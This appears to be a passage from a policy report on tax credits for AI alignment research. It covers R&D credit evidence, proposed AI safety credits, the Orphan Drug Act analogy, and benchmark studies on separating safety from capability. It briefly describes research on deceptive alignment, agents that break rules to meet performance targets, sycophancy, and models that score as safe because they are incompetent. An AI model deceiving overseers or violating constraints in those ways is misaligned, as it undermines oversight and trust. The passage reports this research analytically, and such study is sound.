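One way around this is to compare countries. Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen used differences in tax rules across nine countries from 1979 to 1997 to estimate how the cost of research affects spending on it. By Van Reenen's account of their estimates, a 10% fall in cost raises research by about 1.5% in the first year and about 10% in the long run. If the adjustment follows the steady pattern their model assumes, the increase reaches about 5.6% by the fifth year and 8% by the tenth. That is slow for a government that wants more alignment research before companies build much more capable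 systems.

In a 2016 study, the economist Nirupama Rao examined individual US companies using tax data that included the credits they received. According to Van Reenen, Rao held each company's characteristics as they were before a change in federal law and calculated how the new rules would alter its cost of research. The same change in the law affects companies differently because the credit depends on a company's history, so Rao could separate the effect of the law from the effect of a company's new plans.

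Van Reenen reports long-run responsiveness of around 1 or more from company studies of this kind, including Rao's. But he warns that using a company's old characteristics doesn't fully solve the problem if whatever made it expand last year is still affecting it this year. Companies may also have relabelled other spending as research, which would make the response look larger than it was.

Reviews of the US evidence mostly find that each dollar of credit leads to about one dollar of extra research. Laura Tyson and Greg Linden's review, as summarised by the Congressional Research Service, found less than a dollar in studies covering 1981 to 1985 and between $0.95 and $2.96 in studies covering 1985 to 1997. The weak incentive in the original formula may explain part of the difference, and companies also needed time to learn how to use the credit.

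In August 2008, the British government doubled the asset limit for companies claiming its more generous research tax relief for small and medium-sized firms, from €43 million to €86 million. No other policy used the new limit, and a company's assets in 2007 helped determine whether it qualified. This allowed Dechezleprêtre and colleagues to do something closer to an experiment by comparing companies just below €86 million with companies just above it, which should otherwise have been similar.

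In the 2022 version of the study, presented by its co-author Van Reenen, companies below the limit spent about £138,500 more on research on average. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly £30,000 to £247,000. The relief roughly doubled research spending in 2009–11 and raised patenting by about 60%. The increase in patenting matters because a company can't get more patents just by changing what it calls research in its accounts. Companies working on similar technologies also patented more, at least in small technical fields, which is direct evidence of spillovers.

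A simulation based on these results suggests that the relief raised Britain's research spending by about 13%. This estimate is less certain than the comparison around the limit because it extends the results to other kinds of company. The companies near the €86 million limit were smaller than those in most earlier studies and probably more short of cash, so a tax saving could have affected their plans unusually strongly. A leading AI developer has far more money and may respond much less.

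Estimates by firm size point the same way. In 2020, Appelt and colleagues analysed tax records from 20 countries in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), not including the United States, for 2000 to 2017. The Congressional Research Service gives these results:

| Employees | Extra research per euro of tax support |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 | More than €1.40 |
| 50 to 249 | €1.00 |
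| 250 or more | €0.40 |
| All firms on average | €1.40 |

The researchers thought the differences depended less on the number of employees than on how much research the firms were already doing when they first got the support. An AI company with a few hundred staff and an enormous research budget might therefore respond like a large firm. With a 10% credit on all research, €0.40 per euro corresponds to a responsiveness of about 0.4.

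The 2022 change to US deductions gives a much larger figure. Cowx and colleagues found that the most research-intensive public companies cut their research by 11.6% in the first year. By the calculation above, delaying the deduction raised the cost of research by only about 5.4%, which implies a responsiveness of about 2. Companies also employed fewer people on research, so they didn't just relabel their spending. But interest rates rose sharply in the same year, and the companies suddenly had less cash, which could have forced cuts that a gradual rise in costs would not.

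For a large AI developer, it is probably safer to plan around a responsiveness of 0.4 than 1 or 2, because the 0.4 estimate comes from firms that are large or already do a lot of research. None of these studies focused on AI companies.

### Higher pay and relocated labs

If there are few qualified people, companies may use the credit to compete for them, which raises salaries, so spending can grow more than the amount of research does. Van Reenen cites a 1998 study in which Austan Goolsbee argued that US federal research subsidies mostly raised scientists' wages, though Van Reenen notes that this is hard to establish from national trends. If a credit raises spending by 10% and pay by 5%, the amount of work rises by only about 4.8%. Higher pay may eventually attract more people into research, and companies can recruit abroad in the meantime.

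This could be a serious problem for alignment, where experienced researchers are scarce. If a company hires a specialist away from a rival by offering a higher salary, its alignment budget grows, but the two companies together may do no more alignment research than before.

A tax credit can also attract research that would otherwise have been done elsewhere. Daniel Wilson's 2009 study of state tax credits found a long-run response about as large as the cross-country estimate, but he argued that it came mainly from companies shifting research between states. That may still benefit the state offering the credit, but moving an alignment team from London to San Francisco adds nothing globally if people everywhere can benefit from its work. Studies that measure only the place offering the credit will therefore overstate the global gain.

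### Alignment and capability at the same discount

A general research credit applies to capability research as well as alignment research. Suppose an AI company spends $950 million on capability research and $50 million on alignment research, and a new 10% credit covers all of it. Each dollar of research now costs the company 90 cents. This makes research cheaper relative to advertising or share buybacks, but it doesn't make alignment research cheaper relative to capability research, because the company can still trade one for the other dollar for dollar, as it could before the credit.

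If the responsiveness is 1 for both kinds of research, the company adds $95 million of capability research and $5 million of alignment research. The government loses $110 million in revenue, or $22 for each extra dollar of alignment research. A 10% credit for alignment research alone would add the same $5 million for $5.5 million in lost revenue.

The extra capability research may be valuable for other reasons, and some of it may also help with alignment. But a government that mainly worries alignment will fall behind has paid for 19 times as much new capability research as new alignment research. At a responsiveness of 0.4, both increases are smaller and the ratio is the same.

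The two kinds of research may respond differently. If alignment budgets were more flexible, alignment's share would rise even though its relative price stayed the same. There is no good evidence on which kind responds more.

Real credits can also unintentionally change the price of alignment research relative to capability research, because they cover only some costs. Suppose 80% of an alignment project's costs are wages and other qualifying expenses, while a capability project spends so much on its own chips that only 40% of its costs qualify. A 10% credit on qualifying costs then cuts the cost of the alignment project by 8% and the capability project by 4%, making alignment about 4% cheaper relative to capability. But an alignment project with no link to a product or process gets no credit, so it becomes more expensive relative to the capability project.

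A targeted credit is designed to make alignment research cheaper relative to capability research. If the government adds 20 percentage points for alignment research to a general 10% credit, a dollar of alignment research costs the company 70 cents, while a dollar of capability research still costs 90. The company then has a reason to move researchers from capability to alignment, so alignment research can grow even if the supply of researchers doesn't. It also has a reason to relabel capability work as alignment to claim the larger credit.

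The US research credit already has special provisions for basic research at universities and for energy research, but they appear to have had little effect. Spending under the two provisions was $426 million in 2017, or 0.1% of all spending that qualified for the credit, according to the Congressional Research Service. Both apply mainly to payments to outside organisations, so a credit for a company's own alignment staff might attract more interest.

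## Proposals for an AI safety tax credit and the drug credits they copy

In March 2025 a US advocacy group proposed a tax credit for companies that increase their spending on AI safety research. Two law professors have published a more ambitious plan, modelled on the US credit for testing drugs for rare diseases. Congress has enacted neither proposal, and by late 2026 many of its members were more interested in regulating AI companies than in rewarding them.

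### A 25% credit with conditions

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* would give AI developers a credit worth 25% of what they invest in eight areas of research. These are alignment, security against attacks, robustness and fail-safes, transparency, governance, privacy, fairness, and the ways people work with AI. A developer claiming the credit would have to:

- spend more on this research than it did the year before
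- publish its findings, with redactions where security requires them
- keep an up-to-date public safety framework

The Treasury and the IRS would run the credit and could consult the federal standards agency and the Federal Trade Commission on definitions. The credit would expire after ten years, which would give companies time to plan and Congress a reason to check whether it worked.

A safety framework is a document that explains how a developer tests for dangerous capabilities and what it does when it finds them. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the group's longer explanation of the plan, says the document should include if-then statements about what happens when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had frameworks, so this condition would put little extra burden on the leading developers. The plan lists what a framework must contain but sets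 no limit on the risk a developer may accept.

Alignment is one of the eight areas, and the plan compares a company's total spending across all eight with the previous year's. A company could cut alignment research from $10 million to $5 million, raise privacy research from $29 million to $35 million, and still qualify. It may need the privacy research anyway to comply with data protection law. A government that mainly wants more alignment research would need a separate test for alignment spending.

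Axios reported in March 2025 that the group would press Republicans to put the credit in that year's reconciliation package, a budget bill that the Senate can pass with a simple majority. Congress passed the package in July without the credit. But the same law raised the tax credit for chip factories from 25% to 35%, according to the Cato Institute's *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, so lawmakers weren't opposed to large tax credits for technology companies.

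### $10 million or $2.1 million

Haykel illustrates the plan with a fictional developer that earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. Taking 25% of $40 million gives $10 million, which Haykel calls the "tax-exempt portion" of the company's income. But exempting $10 million of income from tax is very different from giving a $10 million credit:

| | Tax owed at 21% | Saving | Saving per dollar of research |
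|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | $210 million | none | none |
| $10 million of income exempt | $207.9 million | $2.1 million | 5.25 cents |
| $10 million credit | $200 million | $10 million | 25 cents |

The group calls its plan a credit throughout, and Haykel mentions exempt income only as an example of how it might work, so the group probably wants a credit rather than an exemption. A bill would have to specify which, since the credit would be worth almost five times as much.

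An online forum post, *Tax incentives for AI safety*, suggests letting companies deduct an extra 50% of what they pay safety researchers. At the current tax rate, that would save them 10.5 cents per dollar of pay, about twice as much as the exemption and less than half as much as the credit. Its author thought the idea had more problems than benefits.

The fictional developer is also unusually profitable. Ramzanali (2026) points out in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Neither an exemption nor an ordinary credit would save them money now. Haykel suggests that the credit could be refundable for loss-making developers, or that they could sell it to a company that owes tax. The chip-factory credit is already refundable, because companies can choose to receive it in cash.

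### A $1 million increase

Haykel says that the rule about exceeding last year's spending would keep the credit from subsidising existing research. But the example applies the 25% to all $40 million and doesn't include what the company spent the year before. If it had spent $39 million, it would receive a $10 million credit for increasing its spending by $1 million.

| | As a credit | As exempt income |
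|---|---|---|
| 25% of all $40 million | $10 million | $2.1 million |
| 25% of the $1 million increase | $250,000 | $52,500 |

The same proposal could therefore be worth anything from $52,500 to $10 million to the same company.

If any increase unlocks the credit for all of a company's spending, a company that spent $39 million last year would get nothing for spending the same amount again, but $9.75 million for spending one dollar more. Even if it had planned to cut its spending to $30 million, it would gain from adding just over $9 million of research it considered worthless. A company happy with its current budget could raise it by a dollar a year and collect the full credit every time, so the rule would do very little to limit the cost to the government.

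The cliff would also discourage one-off projects. Say the company normally spends about $40 million a year, raising it slightly each year to keep the credit, and is considering a one-year project that would add $20 million. The project would earn it another $5 million in credit. But when spending fell back to $40 million the next year, the company would lose that year's entire $10 million credit. It would have a reason to stretch the project over several years or drop it.

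If the credit covers only increases in research spending, the government stops paying for most existing research, but the incentive nearly disappears. By the earlier calculation, a growing company gains only 2.3 cents from spending an extra dollar on research, because that dollar also raises next year's base.

A fixed base would avoid both problems. For example, Congress could pay 25% of whatever a company spends on safety research above its 2024 level, in every year until the credit expires. An extra dollar would earn the full 25 cents, and this year's research wouldn't reduce the company's later credits. The main drawback is that a fixed base would favour companies that did very little safety research in 2024. It would also become a less accurate estimate of what a company would spend without the credit, because a company that grew tenfold would have spent more on safety anyway.

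### Credits for research and for buyers, with a threat of repayment

In *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 article in the *SMU Law Review*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose three measures: a tax credit for AI safety research, incentives for customers who buy safe AI products, and taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work. They argue that these measures can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable.

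By their account, AI labs invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. A research credit would barely change that ratio. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on capability research and $20 million on safety research, a ratio of 50 to 1. With a 25% credit on all of its safety research and a responsiveness of 0.4, the cautious estimate for large firms, the company would add about $2 million, lowering the ratio to about 45 to 1. With a responsiveness of 1, the ratio would be 40 to 1. The credit could still be worth its cost, since nobody knows what the right ratio is.

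The tax scholar Doron Narotzki reviewed an earlier draft in which the research incentives covered staff training, alignment research, interpretability, and testing whether systems withstand attacks. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel wanted to start with broad spending categories that officials could verify, then refine them later, because waiting for perfect measures would favour capability research.

The credit for buyers works more like a subsidy for energy-efficient fridges. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026), a shorter essay on the same ideas, gives the example of a business that gets a 10% tax credit on what it pays for a certified AI model. Foreign developers would also have to meet the standard to get the same advantage with American customers. Arbel notes that Korean appliance makers and Japanese car makers redesigned their products to qualify for American energy incentives.

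This could solve a problem that a research credit can't. In the earlier example, a company left its monitor switched off because running it would lose the company $3 million a year. Now suppose certification requires the monitor, and the company sells $100 million of AI services a year to businesses that can use the credit. The credit saves its customers $10 million. If the company can raise its prices to capture a third of that, it earns about an extra $3.3 million, which covers the loss.

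But the government has to pay 10% of all certified sales, however little the developer spent on becoming safer. If a developer with $10 billion in sales was already safe enough to qualify, the credit would cost $1 billion a year without preventing any harm. The credit also depends on being able to certify safety. Arbel's list includes resistance to "deceptive alignment", where a model behaves well only because it expects to benefit from appearing aligned, and there is no accepted test for that. Arbel concedes that AI doesn't yet have an equivalent of the three-point seat belt, a known device that regulators can require.

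The plan for recovering tax benefits has changed. The abstract of the 2025 draft, in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*, lists "escalating tax penalties for non-compliance" as a separate measure. According to Narotzki, these penalties included surcharges on developers whose systems cause foreseeable harm, as well as repayment of earlier tax benefits after a serious safety failure. The published article's abstract mentions only the recovery of benefits.

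Without the surcharges, the threat of repayment would be weak. A developer that received $10 million a year in credits for five years and then had a serious accident would owe at most $50 million, which might be trivial compared to the harm. A developer that had never done any safety research would owe nothing, because it had never claimed the credit. The threat could also make companies reluctant to report failures that researchers need to learn from. Surcharges would work better because they apply to every developer, but they are the kind of mandate the scheme was meant to avoid.

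Other tax proposals address different problems. *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?* (Avi-Yonah, 2025) suggests that tax incentives could help limit copyright infringement and "hallucinations", where a model makes things up. Customers already complain about hallucinations, so research on them is probably closer to project A in the earlier example than to project C.

### Why offer rewards instead of making rules?

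Arbel argues that US policymakers see AI as a race with China and resist anything that might slow American companies down. A tax credit doesn't slow them down, and senators can support it without having to defend a restriction on US firms. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel add that American rules would burden only American companies, or at least that lawmakers see them that way. If so, the case for rewards gets stronger as competition with China intensifies.

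Tax credits also have a procedural advantage in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, but a tax credit can go into a reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority. Rules on how AI companies test their models generally can't be included, because reconciliation is reserved for measures that mainly affect the budget.

Arbel sees rewards as a way to improve rules as well as a substitute for them. Regulators don't yet know what to require, so research that companies do now could help them write better standards later. Once leading developers adopt a practice, courts could also treat it as the reasonable care that other developers owe to the people they might harm.

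He also hopes rewards would strengthen the people inside AI companies who care most about safety. His examples are Volvo, which let other car makers use its three-point seat belt in 1959, and the nuclear industry, which set up its own safety institute after the Three Mile Island accident. Neither example involves a tax credit. The nuclear institute also worked alongside a federal regulator that could shut plants down, so it is weak evidence of what voluntary safety efforts achieve on their own.

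The incentives may also be less harmless than Arbel suggests. Narotzki points to the lack of accepted ways to measure safety, the IRS's limited expertise in AI, and the likelihood that companies would lobby for weak standards or move abroad to avoid penalties. The concern about relocation applies mainly to the penalties, since a credit gives companies no reason to leave.

Arbel regards relabelling as the most serious objection. He answers that AI companies already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so it would be irrational for them to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy into more capability research. That may be true, but a company can relabel its research without changing it at all. If it reports $100 million of existing capability work as safety research, a 25% credit on all qualifying spending gives it $25 million. The temptation to do this depends on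 how well the IRS can tell the two kinds of research apart.

A subsidy can also change how developers compete. Jensen (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, uses a theoretical model to study how the price of computing power affects safety. In the model, subsidising a developer that cares much more about safety than its rivals often makes the outcome safer, but subsidising one that cares only somewhat more can often be harmful. This applies more to unrestricted support than to a credit tied to safety research. But if a company receives $10 million for safety research it would have done anyway, it can spend the $10 million on capabilities.

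### Congress in late 2026

Some senators have considered mandates for AI developers, contrary to the claim that nobody in Washington will. In September 2026, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* described negotiations involving Senate majority leader John Thune, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They were discussing a duty for developers to take reasonable precautions, with government auditors who could test their products. Anthropic had drafted its own bill, which would let federal judges halt a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*.

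Then Democrats won the November elections by a wide margin. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI and other global problems, gives their totals as 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. He also says four in five Americans want safety rules even if they slow AI down, and he thinks an AI bill could probably get past a filibuster.

The president is the larger obstacle. Donald Trump has suggested he wouldn't sign new rules for AI, and Congress would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a veto. The industry is also still spending money to oppose mandates. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reported that the political group Leading the Future, which opposes rules that "unduly constrain" AI development, was spending millions on at least 48 congressional races. Arbel's argument therefore still holds in a narrower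 form, which is that this Congress and this president might both accept a tax credit.

Giving AI companies money has become harder to defend. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, according to Ramzanali, who also cites a poll in which 64% of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. His paper lists 34 ways to tax the industry. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June based on one such idea, which LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* explains. AI companies would pay the tax in shares, so the public would own part of them. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, count tax relief among the ways a government can covertly rescue an industry. A safety credit would be easy to attack on the same grounds, especially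 if it paid companies for research they were already doing.

The chip-factory credit suggests that a tax credit can cost far more than expected. When it became law in 2022, Congress's official estimate was $24.3 billion over ten years. The Cato Institute, using official figures, now puts the cost at over $70 billion. The estimate rose partly because Congress has since raised the rate. Cato generally opposes subsidies, and argues that companies would have made most of the investments anyway. A credit can also quickly outgrow a grant programme with the same purpose. By Cato's figures, Intel recorded $5.4 billion in chip credits in 2025 and $769 million in chip grants.

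That credit is due to expire for factories that start construction after 2026, and companies want Congress to extend it, possibly in a year-end tax package. Supporters of a safety credit could try to add it to the same package. OpenAI has been lobbying over the ordinary research credit, and in June 2026 it asked the Treasury to update a rule on computing costs, which would make capability research cheaper too. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026) argued that the existing rule might exclude a whole class of technology research.

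Under some proposals, the government would pay for safety research without using the tax code. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggested that if automated AI research crossed a dangerous threshold, the government should give companies incentives to move resources into safer activities, including safety research. Under its full plan, which appears in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the federal AI centre would sign contracts directly with leading developers and, for example, subsidise computing power for their alignment teams. Officials would then know which team they were paying for, but would have to negotiate with each company.

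A narrower idea is to give tax incentives to companies whose models pass an independent security audit. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will either the U.S. or UK enact a law granting tax incentives* (2025) asks forecasters whether either country will do this by 2029. When the question opened in September 2025, no such legislation had gone beyond the proposal stage. The incentive would reward a result, but only in security, and a company could qualify without doing any alignment research.

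### What the Orphan Drug Act did

Both Arbel's essay and the earlier draft with Eyal-Cohen use the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983 as their model. An "orphan" drug either treats a disease that affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States or has no reasonable prospect of recovering its costs from US sales. The FDA, the US drug regulator, has approved hundreds of these drugs since the Act, and approved about ten in the decade before it.

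As Arbel points out, large drug companies had plenty of money before 1983 but spent it on common diseases, so the drug tax credit had to change how they allocated it. AI companies are in a similar position. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a safety team and, by Arbel's account, gave it 1% to 2%. A credit could help the safety team get more computing power if the company considers the tax saving when deciding how to allocate it.

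However, the Act did several things at once. It gave companies a tax credit for half the cost of testing an orphan drug on people. Congress cut this to a quarter from 2018, the same rate as in the AI proposal. The Act also gave companies seven years of market exclusivity, during which the FDA can't approve another company's version of the drug for the same disease, and created grants for research on rare diseases.

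The credit's share of the increase is hard to estimate, partly because the measures reinforce one another. Suppose testing a drug costs $100 million. After production costs, the drug would earn $40 million without exclusivity and $60 million with it.

| | Company's cost | Earnings | Does it go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | $100 million | $40 million | No |
| 50% credit only | $50 million | $40 million | No |
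| Exclusivity only | $100 million | $60 million | No |
| Both | $50 million | $60 million | Yes |

The company needs both, so there is no sensible way to give the credit a percentage of the responsibility.

Economist Wesley Yin's *Market Incentives and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2008) examined new clinical trials for a large set of rare diseases. It found that the Orphan Drug Act led to a lasting increase in trials for the more common of these diseases, but only a one-off increase for the rarest. Yin concluded that tax credits can stimulate private research but that the effect depends on how much a product could earn. The study doesn't fully separate the effect of the credit from that of market exclusivity, since both began in 1983 and exclusivity is also worth more when there are more patients. Its results do count against the idea that a credit alone can sustain research with almost no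 market.

Ernst & Young estimated in 2015 that companies would have developed about a third fewer orphan drugs without the credit. A biotechnology trade association and a patients' organisation commissioned the estimate while campaigning to keep the credit, so the figure deserves some caution.

Since 2000 the European Union has given orphan drugs ten years of exclusivity but no EU-wide tax credit, and companies have still developed many of them. That suggests exclusivity matters. But a company can test a drug once and sell it in both Europe and the United States, so the American credit has probably helped pay for some of Europe's orphan drugs too.

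The 2018 cut may be more informative because exclusivity stayed the same. It raised a company's cost of orphan drug trials from 50% to 75% of what it would be without the credit, a 50% increase. About half of the new drugs the FDA approves each year are still for rare diseases, but many of them were already in trials before 2018. A better test would compare the number of new trials for rare and common diseases before and after the cut. This comparison would still need care, because the same law reduced the corporate tax rate and made all successful drugs more profitable.

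### A vaccine credit that few companies wanted

Britain tried something similar in 2002 with Vaccine Research Relief, for research on vaccines and treatments for malaria, tuberculosis and HIV/AIDS. Companies could deduct an extra 50% of their qualifying costs, on top of the ordinary deduction for research. At the 30% corporate tax rate of the time, the extra deduction saved them 15 pence per pound spent. The government later cut the extra deduction to 40%, and by 2016 the tax rate had fallen to 20%, so the saving was down to 8 pence.

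Only a few companies claimed the relief in a typical year. The government withdrew it from small and medium-sized firms in 2012 and abolished it in 2017.

The most likely explanation is that the relief reduced the cost of research without giving anyone more money to buy the result. Suppose a malaria vaccine would cost £100 million to develop and earn £20 million, because most of the people who need it are poor. A 15% saving would still leave the company £65 million short. Rare diseases have few patients, but insurers may pay hundreds of thousands of dollars for each one. The British relief was also much less generous than the American credit, so the comparison doesn't prove that a 50% credit for malaria research would have failed.

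Kremer had anticipated some of these problems. He objected to research credits for vaccines on several grounds:

- A credit pays for research whether or not it leads to a vaccine.
- Companies can attribute other work to the target disease. For example, a substance that strengthens the body's response to many vaccines could become "malaria research" at tax time.
- Companies may develop the wrong product. A vaccine that protects tourists and soldiers for a few months could qualify, but it would be of little use to a child who lives with malaria all year.
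- A credit doesn't help poor countries afford the vaccine once it exists.

Kremer preferred a commitment to buy an effective vaccine, so that companies would be paid only if they succeeded.

His third objection may be the most important one for alignment. Alignment research might include both stopping a chatbot from embarrassing corporate customers and working out how to control much more capable systems. An AI company could use a safety credit for the first, because its customers will pay for it, and leave the second to others.

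### Alignment research has no FDA

The orphan drug credit is clearly defined. It covers tests on people, for a particular disease, after the FDA has agreed that the drug qualifies as an orphan. Companies can still try to game this, for instance by defining a disease narrowly enough to stay below the limit of 200,000 patients, but officials can at least count patients. The AI proposals have no equivalent number for alignment research.

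A drug also has to pass an approval test before anyone can sell it. The credit covers only part of a company's costs, and the company earns back the rest only if the drug is approved, so it has a strong reason to do research that works. By contrast, a company can finish an alignment project, claim the credit and move on without finding out whether the method makes a future system safer.

The analogy with drug credits works best for safety products that somebody will buy. A monitor for AI agents resembles an orphan drug in that a bank or hospital might pay for it, and a credit could make it worth developing for a small market. A mathematical theory of how to control systems that don't exist yet is more like a malaria vaccine in the British example, because even with a generous credit, the company would still bear some of the cost and have no customers.

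Exclusivity for companies is one of the Orphan Drug Act's main features, but the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation would make companies publish their findings. Publication helps spread safety methods, which is a large part of the reason for subsidising the research, but requiring it can cancel out the credit's incentive. Suppose a $10 million project would be worth $9 million to a company that kept the results secret and $6 million if it published them. With a 25% credit and no publication rule, the company gains $1.5 million. If it has to publish, it would lose $1.5 million, so it doesn't do the research.

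Arbel recognises this problem and suggests giving the inventor of a safety method a patent, with a duty to license it to everyone at a modest price. In the example, the company would need at least $1.5 million in royalties to break even. He also suggests that the government favour companies with good safety records when it buys AI systems, which would give them some of the extra revenue that drug companies get from exclusivity. Both ideas are more useful for a monitor than for a theory, because rivals owe royalties only on methods they use, and a government can only buy a product that exists.

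## Telling alignment research from capability research

A general research credit only requires companies and tax officials to decide whether a project is research, but a credit for alignment research also requires them to decide what kind of research it is. In the earlier example, where alignment research earned an extra 20 percentage points, a company would gain 20 cents for every dollar it reclassified from capability to alignment research on its tax return. The law therefore has to distinguish between the two, even though a lot of real research belongs to both categories.

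### Human feedback as a test case

RLHF, or training on human preferences, shows why alignment research is hard to tell from capability research. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) lists it first among the mechanisms for aligning AI with human values. RLHF also helped turn systems that only continued text into chatbots that people would pay for.

Whether RLHF improves performance depends on the model, so officials couldn't use that test to tell whether RLHF work is alignment or capability research. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT models got worse at some standard language tasks after RLHF. It also cites a later study in which RLHF reduced the performance of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but improved it in models with 13 billion and 52 billion. The same technique could therefore look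 like pure alignment research in a small model and partly like capability research in a large one.

The law could look at the purpose of the research instead. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) discusses a definition under which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This definition may suit researchers deciding what their field should cover, but a tax official can't observe a company's aims. A company may also have several aims. For example, the engineers on an RLHF project may want to prevent harm while the managers who approve the budget want to sell more subscriptions.

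A list of topics is easier to apply. Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a tax credit covering eight research areas, and describes alignment as "approaches to ensuring AI systems align with human values". Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits that description, so a company could claim the credit for making its chatbot more pleasant to talk to. But excluding RLHF by name would also exclude the work of some alignment researchers, who study how it fails, for instance by teaching models to flatter their users.

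### The 2024 benchmark study

The law could also define alignment research by its results, if tests could separate gains in safety from gains in capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether the tests that researchers were using at the time could do this. Their method had three steps:

1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
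2. Combine these into one capability score per model, weighting the tests to capture as much as possible of the difference between models. The combined score accounted for about 71% of the variation.
3. Rank the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, then calculate how closely the two rankings match. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order.

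They repeated the last step with the amount of computing power used to train each model. Higher benchmark scores always mean safer behaviour in these results:

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI (QuALITY) | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Recognising everyday ethical considerations (ETHICS) | 0.82 | 0.82 |
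| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Giving answers that people would prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Resisting prompts that people wrote to get around safeguards | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion (Sycophancy) | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 | −0.91 |

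Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. A company could improve its results on the first four benchmarks in the table just by training a bigger model and then describe this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". The MT-Bench result helps explain why RLHF is hard to classify, since people prefer answers from a more intelligent assistant.

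Two measures of the same property can also differ widely in how closely they track accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, includes a component that improves as the model gets more answers right, and it had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. Another measure, based only on the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of 0.20. If a tax rule let companies choose the measure, they could choose the Brier score and count ordinary gains in accuracy as better calibration.

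The study compared different models, so it doesn't show that every project aimed at a benchmark correlated with capability is capability research. A team might make a particular model more truthful without making it better at anything else. A tax rule could require companies to test the same model's safety and capability before and after the work. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will follow such norms, but a tax authority could refuse to pay companies that don't. The rule still wouldn't help classify interpretability research, which the study left out for lack of established benchmarks, or mathematical theory.

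The correlations may be more useful for deciding which research needs a subsidy. If models become more truthful as they become more capable, companies will make them more truthful without a subsidy. Ren and colleagues recommend working on problems that will remain or get worse as models improve. Following this advice would rule out many projects like A in the earlier example.

### What later studies found

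More recent tests suggest that capability gains often do little for safety. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models take dangerous actions in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measured capability with LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between pairs of answers. About 16 months earlier, Ren and colleagues had used the same leaderboard, then called Chatbot Arena, as an alignment benchmark.

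On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a human rights benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) examined whether agents break rules to meet performance targets. In one model family, the larger model behaved much better than the smaller one, but the reverse was true in another.

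Canale argues that researchers should ask separately for each risk how much work it takes to keep a model safe as it grows. In a pilot on Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, Canale estimated the training compute needed to reduce each problem to a fixed level. For a tenfold increase in model size, the estimates imply about three times as much compute to correct risky statements about what the model would do, and about 11% less to correct false answers. The results for sycophancy were inconclusive. This is one researcher's preprint, based on simple two-choice tests, and Canale makes no claim about today's leading models. But if problems do become harder or easier at different rates, Congress would have to keep updating any list of topics that need support.

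Writing a correlation into law would also be risky, because it can depend on how a benchmark is scored. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One benchmark, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if the record of an agent's actions is unsafe. Models' balanced accuracy, which weights safe and unsafe records equally, had a correlation of 0.71 with a standard test of knowledge. Their ability to recognise harmless records had a correlation of only 0.16 with the same test.

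That second figure was 0.85 when the researchers had tested just nine models. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 0.4 as low. If the law used that cutoff, research on recognising harmless records would have failed the test after nine models and passed it after 20.

A model can also look safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm, another of the benchmarks, gives models a better safety score when they complete less of a harmful task, whether or not they refuse it. A company could therefore improve its score by making its agent worse at everything. The safest of 18 models by this measure was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that flagged 96% of R-Judge's harmless records as unsafe.

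### Relabelling under ordinary research credits

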